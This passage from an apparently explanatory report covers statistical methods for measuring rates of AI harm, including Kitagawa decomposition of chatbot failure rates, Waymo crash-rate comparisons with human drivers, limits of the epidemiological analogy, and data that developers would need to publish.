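Standardisation shows what would have happened with a fixed mix. In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the actual change in an overall rate into a part due to changed rates and a part due to changed mix. For each category, with w for its share of requests and r for its failure rate:

- rate effect = (later r − earlier r) × average of the two w's
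- mix effect = (later w − earlier w) × average of the two r's

The effects for the chatbot, in percentage points, are:

| | Rate effect | Mix effect |
|---|---|---|
| Risky requests | −5 × 0.2 = −1.00 | 0.2 × 7.5 = +1.500 |
| Ordinary requests | −0.05 × 0.8 = −0.04 | −0.2 × 0.075 = −0.015 |
| Total | −1.04 | +1.485 |

The totals add up to +0.445 percentage points, which matches the rise from 1.09% to 1.535%. The developer can therefore say that lower failure rates lowered the overall rate by 1.04 points, while the changed mix of requests raised it by 1.485 points.

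Averaging the two periods is a convention. Lower failure rates account for −0.545 points when weighted by the original mix of requests and −1.535 when weighted by the later mix. Kitagawa's figure is the midpoint, so there is no need to choose which period comes first in the calculation.

The decomposition is arithmetic and does not identify causes. If the developer advertised the chatbot to security researchers, the developer partly caused the mix effect. If the chatbot began to answer risky questions more helpfully, more people may have asked them, so the two effects are not really separate.

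The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the requests. Suppose half of the risky requests are severe, with a failure rate of 18%, and half are mild, with a rate of 2%, so the average is 10%. If the severe share later falls to 19%, the average drops to about 5%, although neither rate has changed. An analyst who treats all risky requests as one category would then mistake the shift to milder requests for an improvement in the system.

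Replaying the same ordinary conversations through two models, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6, avoids some of these problems because both models receive the same requests.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars are the best case for comparing rates of harm in use, because companies must report crashes and miles are an obvious measure of exposure. But companies do not have to report mileage, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, points out in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo publishes its driverless miles, but other operators do not.

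The main peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It divides crashes into 11 types and compares the rate of each with a human rate derived from police reports and mileage. A summary by Human Progress gives reductions in injury crashes of 96% at intersections, 93% for single-vehicle crashes, 92% for crashes involving pedestrians and 82% for crashes involving cyclists.

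Such figures depend on the human rate that the researchers choose. Waymo's own safety page lists a human benchmark for crashes with serious injuries of 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. A fleet that moved from Phoenix to San Francisco would probably have more crashes even if its software got no worse. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that dividing by exposure does not make a comparison valid if the places and driving conditions differ.

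In a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS independently compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with human crashes in the same urban areas. They left freeways out of the human figures because driverless Waymos did not use them in that period. They did not adjust for time of day or type of vehicle because the human mileage data are not broken down by either.

Under-reporting is the harder problem. People fail to report about half of all crashes to the police, and about a third of crashes with injuries. If human drivers have two reported crashes per million miles, and a driverless fleet that reports every crash also has two, the fleet looks no safer. But if the human drivers also had two unreported crashes per million miles, the fleet's true crash rate is half theirs.

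Researchers have tried three solutions:

- Waymo's researchers add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total, and also compare severe crashes, which people are more likely to report.
- Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which was 22% of them.
- Others use insurance claims instead of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than among human drivers in general.

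The IIHS analysis found 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. At the human rate, the same mileage would have produced about 200 crashes. Sampling error in the count of 64 would by itself put the reduction between about 59% and 75%. That range does not include the uncertainty about which crashes people would have reported.

Those judgements affect the estimated reduction. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar test to the crash descriptions and classed 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. If the number of Waymo's driverless crashes classed as reportable rose in the same proportion, the reduction would be about 60% instead of 68%. The descriptions are also incomplete because the companies write them. In 512 crashes where the company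 had named a police agency elsewhere on the form, 46% of the descriptions did not mention the police and contained nothing the model took as a sign that the crash was reportable.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have nobody inside to injure. About half of the driverless vehicles in crashes had no passengers. Among the crashes that Jang compared, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles caused an injury, against 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless vehicles with passengers, their share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap. Part of the 81% reduction in injury crashes per mile that IIHS found may therefore come from empty cars rather than safer driving.

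The overall reduction also varied widely between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above in Austin, where it had driven little. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. The article also describes the average human driver as too low a standard. Beating an average that includes drunk and drowsy drivers is good evidence that replacing typical drivers would prevent crashes, but it doesn't show that the cars are as safe as they could reasonably be.

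These objections make the size of the advantage uncertain, but eliminating it would take several large errors in the same direction. The figures combine all four years from 2021 to 2024, so they do not show whether Waymo improved over that period.

When an operator doesn't disclose its mileage, a method called quasi-induced exposure can partly substitute for it. The method assumes that cars get hit from behind roughly in proportion to how much they drive. The number of times a fleet hits the car in front, divided by the number of times another car hits it from behind, therefore gives a rough rate. The ratio for human drivers is 1. For driverless vehicles in the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found a ratio of 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.23. The method fails if driverless vehicles brake so abruptly that other drivers hit them more often. Applying it to chatbots would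 require a type of incident whose frequency depends on how much people use the system but not on how safe it is, and no candidate is obvious.

### How far the analogy with epidemiology holds

The methods above rely on four assumptions that are reasonable for many diseases and fairly reasonable for cars, but each is less reasonable for other AI systems.

A rate of harm first requires someone to define the units at risk. A mile is a natural unit for a car, but a chatbot's exposure could be measured in messages, conversations or users. The choice matters most when harm builds up slowly. Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of talking to a companion chatbot. They point out that in such a case no single reply has to break a safety rule, so the rate per message could be zero. The people at risk may also not be users. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, students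 used an app to make fake nude images of classmates who had never used it. The solution is to define the unit for each harm separately, as Mengesha and colleagues do, and to report more than one denominator when the choice is debatable.

The second assumption is that failures are independent, or at least that analysts can model how they cluster. Two people usually have heart attacks for separate reasons, whereas every copy of a model has the same faults. At an expected failure rate of 0.8%, B would fail about 80,000 times in ten million requests. If failures were independent, the total would rarely differ from 80,000 by more than about 550. If an undiscovered fault can raise or lower the rate of a whole release by a fifth, the total can differ by 16,000. Analysts can measure one release very precisely from ten million requests, but they learn little about how the developer's next release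 will behave.

Infectious disease is a better comparison for AI failures than heart attacks, because its investigators count outbreaks as well as patients. AI developers could likewise trace failures to their causes and report the number of distinct faults alongside the number of failures. Analysts can also use statistical models that allow for extra variation. News coverage adds further clustering, because several reports can describe the same incident. The 75 driverless-car incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied had generated 565 reports.

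Third, the population has to last long enough to follow. Demographers can follow the same children from birth to the age of five, but a developer may replace a model within months. In Mengesha and colleagues' estimates, ChatGPT had three different failure rates during 2025 (60%, 20% and 8%), and an annual average describes none of them. Labelling every request and failure with the model version would fix this. Better still, a developer could randomly split its traffic between the old and new versions for a few weeks, so that both faced the same mix of users and requests and the same press attention.

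The requests users send change even when the model does not. Standardisation can adjust for changes in the proportions of existing kinds of request, but not for a kind that did not exist in the earlier period, because there is no earlier failure rate for it. The developer can report the new kind separately or, if the old model can attempt such requests, run it on saved examples of them.

Attackers are a more serious problem because they change their requests in response to the system's defences. Failed attacks also often go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues studied data breaches in large financial organisations and found that 96% of the security incidents recorded in the later period were successful breaches. They think this reflects which cases get reported, not how often attacks succeed. They could not classify the trends for AI-enabled cyberattacks or deepfake scams. A developer can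 count the attempts that its system blocks. It can also test each version on a fixed set of old attacks, to see whether old weaknesses remain, and on new attacks from people who have studied that version's defences, to see how the system copes with attackers who have adapted.

The fourth assumption is that the share of harms reported stays constant. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals because a constant bias cancels out. If a database always captures 5% of harms, its count doubles when harm doubles. But the change in the crash-reporting threshold in 2025 and the coverage of Cruise's suspension in 2023 show that the share captured can easily change.

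Epidemiologists sometimes estimate missing cases by comparing two lists. If one database has 100 incidents, another has 80 and 40 appear in both, then the second has captured 40% of the first's incidents. If it captures the same share of all incidents, the total is 80/0.4, or 200. This method assumes that the lists are independent, but AI incident databases draw largely on the same news stories, so they overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. Checking a random sample of actual use is more dependable than relying on reports, but only the developer, or an auditor with access to its records, can do it.

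### What developers would have to publish

Most of these repairs need data that only developers hold. For each model version and month, outsiders would need:

| Data | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Number of requests, conversations and users | Estimating total failures, and rates with different denominators |
| Share of requests in each category | Standardisation |
| Failures and sample size in each category | Kitagawa's decomposition, with margins of error |
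| Definitions of categories, and the judge's error rates | Checking that the later figures measure the same thing |
| Attacks blocked as well as attacks that succeeded | A denominator for deliberate misuse |
| Number of distinct faults, and failures traced to each | Allowing for failures with a common cause |
| Dates when incidents happened and when someone reported them | Correcting for delays |

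Developers can check fewer requests if they sample each category separately. In the chatbot example, detecting that the failure rate has halved takes about 430 requests per version in the risky category and about 47,000 in the ordinary one. A simple random sample of all traffic would consist mostly of ordinary requests, which cause few of the failures. The developer can instead check a higher proportion of the risky requests and then weight each category's failure rate by its share of traffic.

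The developer has to sort requests into categories the same way at both dates. If a new classifier labels more requests as risky, it will move many harmless ones into the risky category and lower that category's failure rate even if the model hasn't changed. Saving a sample of old requests, with users' consent and personal details removed, would let the developer classify them again with the new classifier.

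Current laws require little of the reporting needed to measure rates of harm. The EU's AI Act provides for companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but the authorities don't have to publish the reports. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, cover only a few leading developers and the most serious events. None of these reporting duties would produce the regular figures on use needed to turn incident counts into rates.

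Developers who consider traffic figures commercially sensitive could withhold the total number of requests and still publish each category's share and failure rate. For the chatbot with two categories, that means publishing six numbers: the risky share and the two failure rates at each of the two dates. Readers could then calculate the standardised rates and separate the effect of a safer model from the effect of riskier requests, but they couldn't work out how many people the failures affected.
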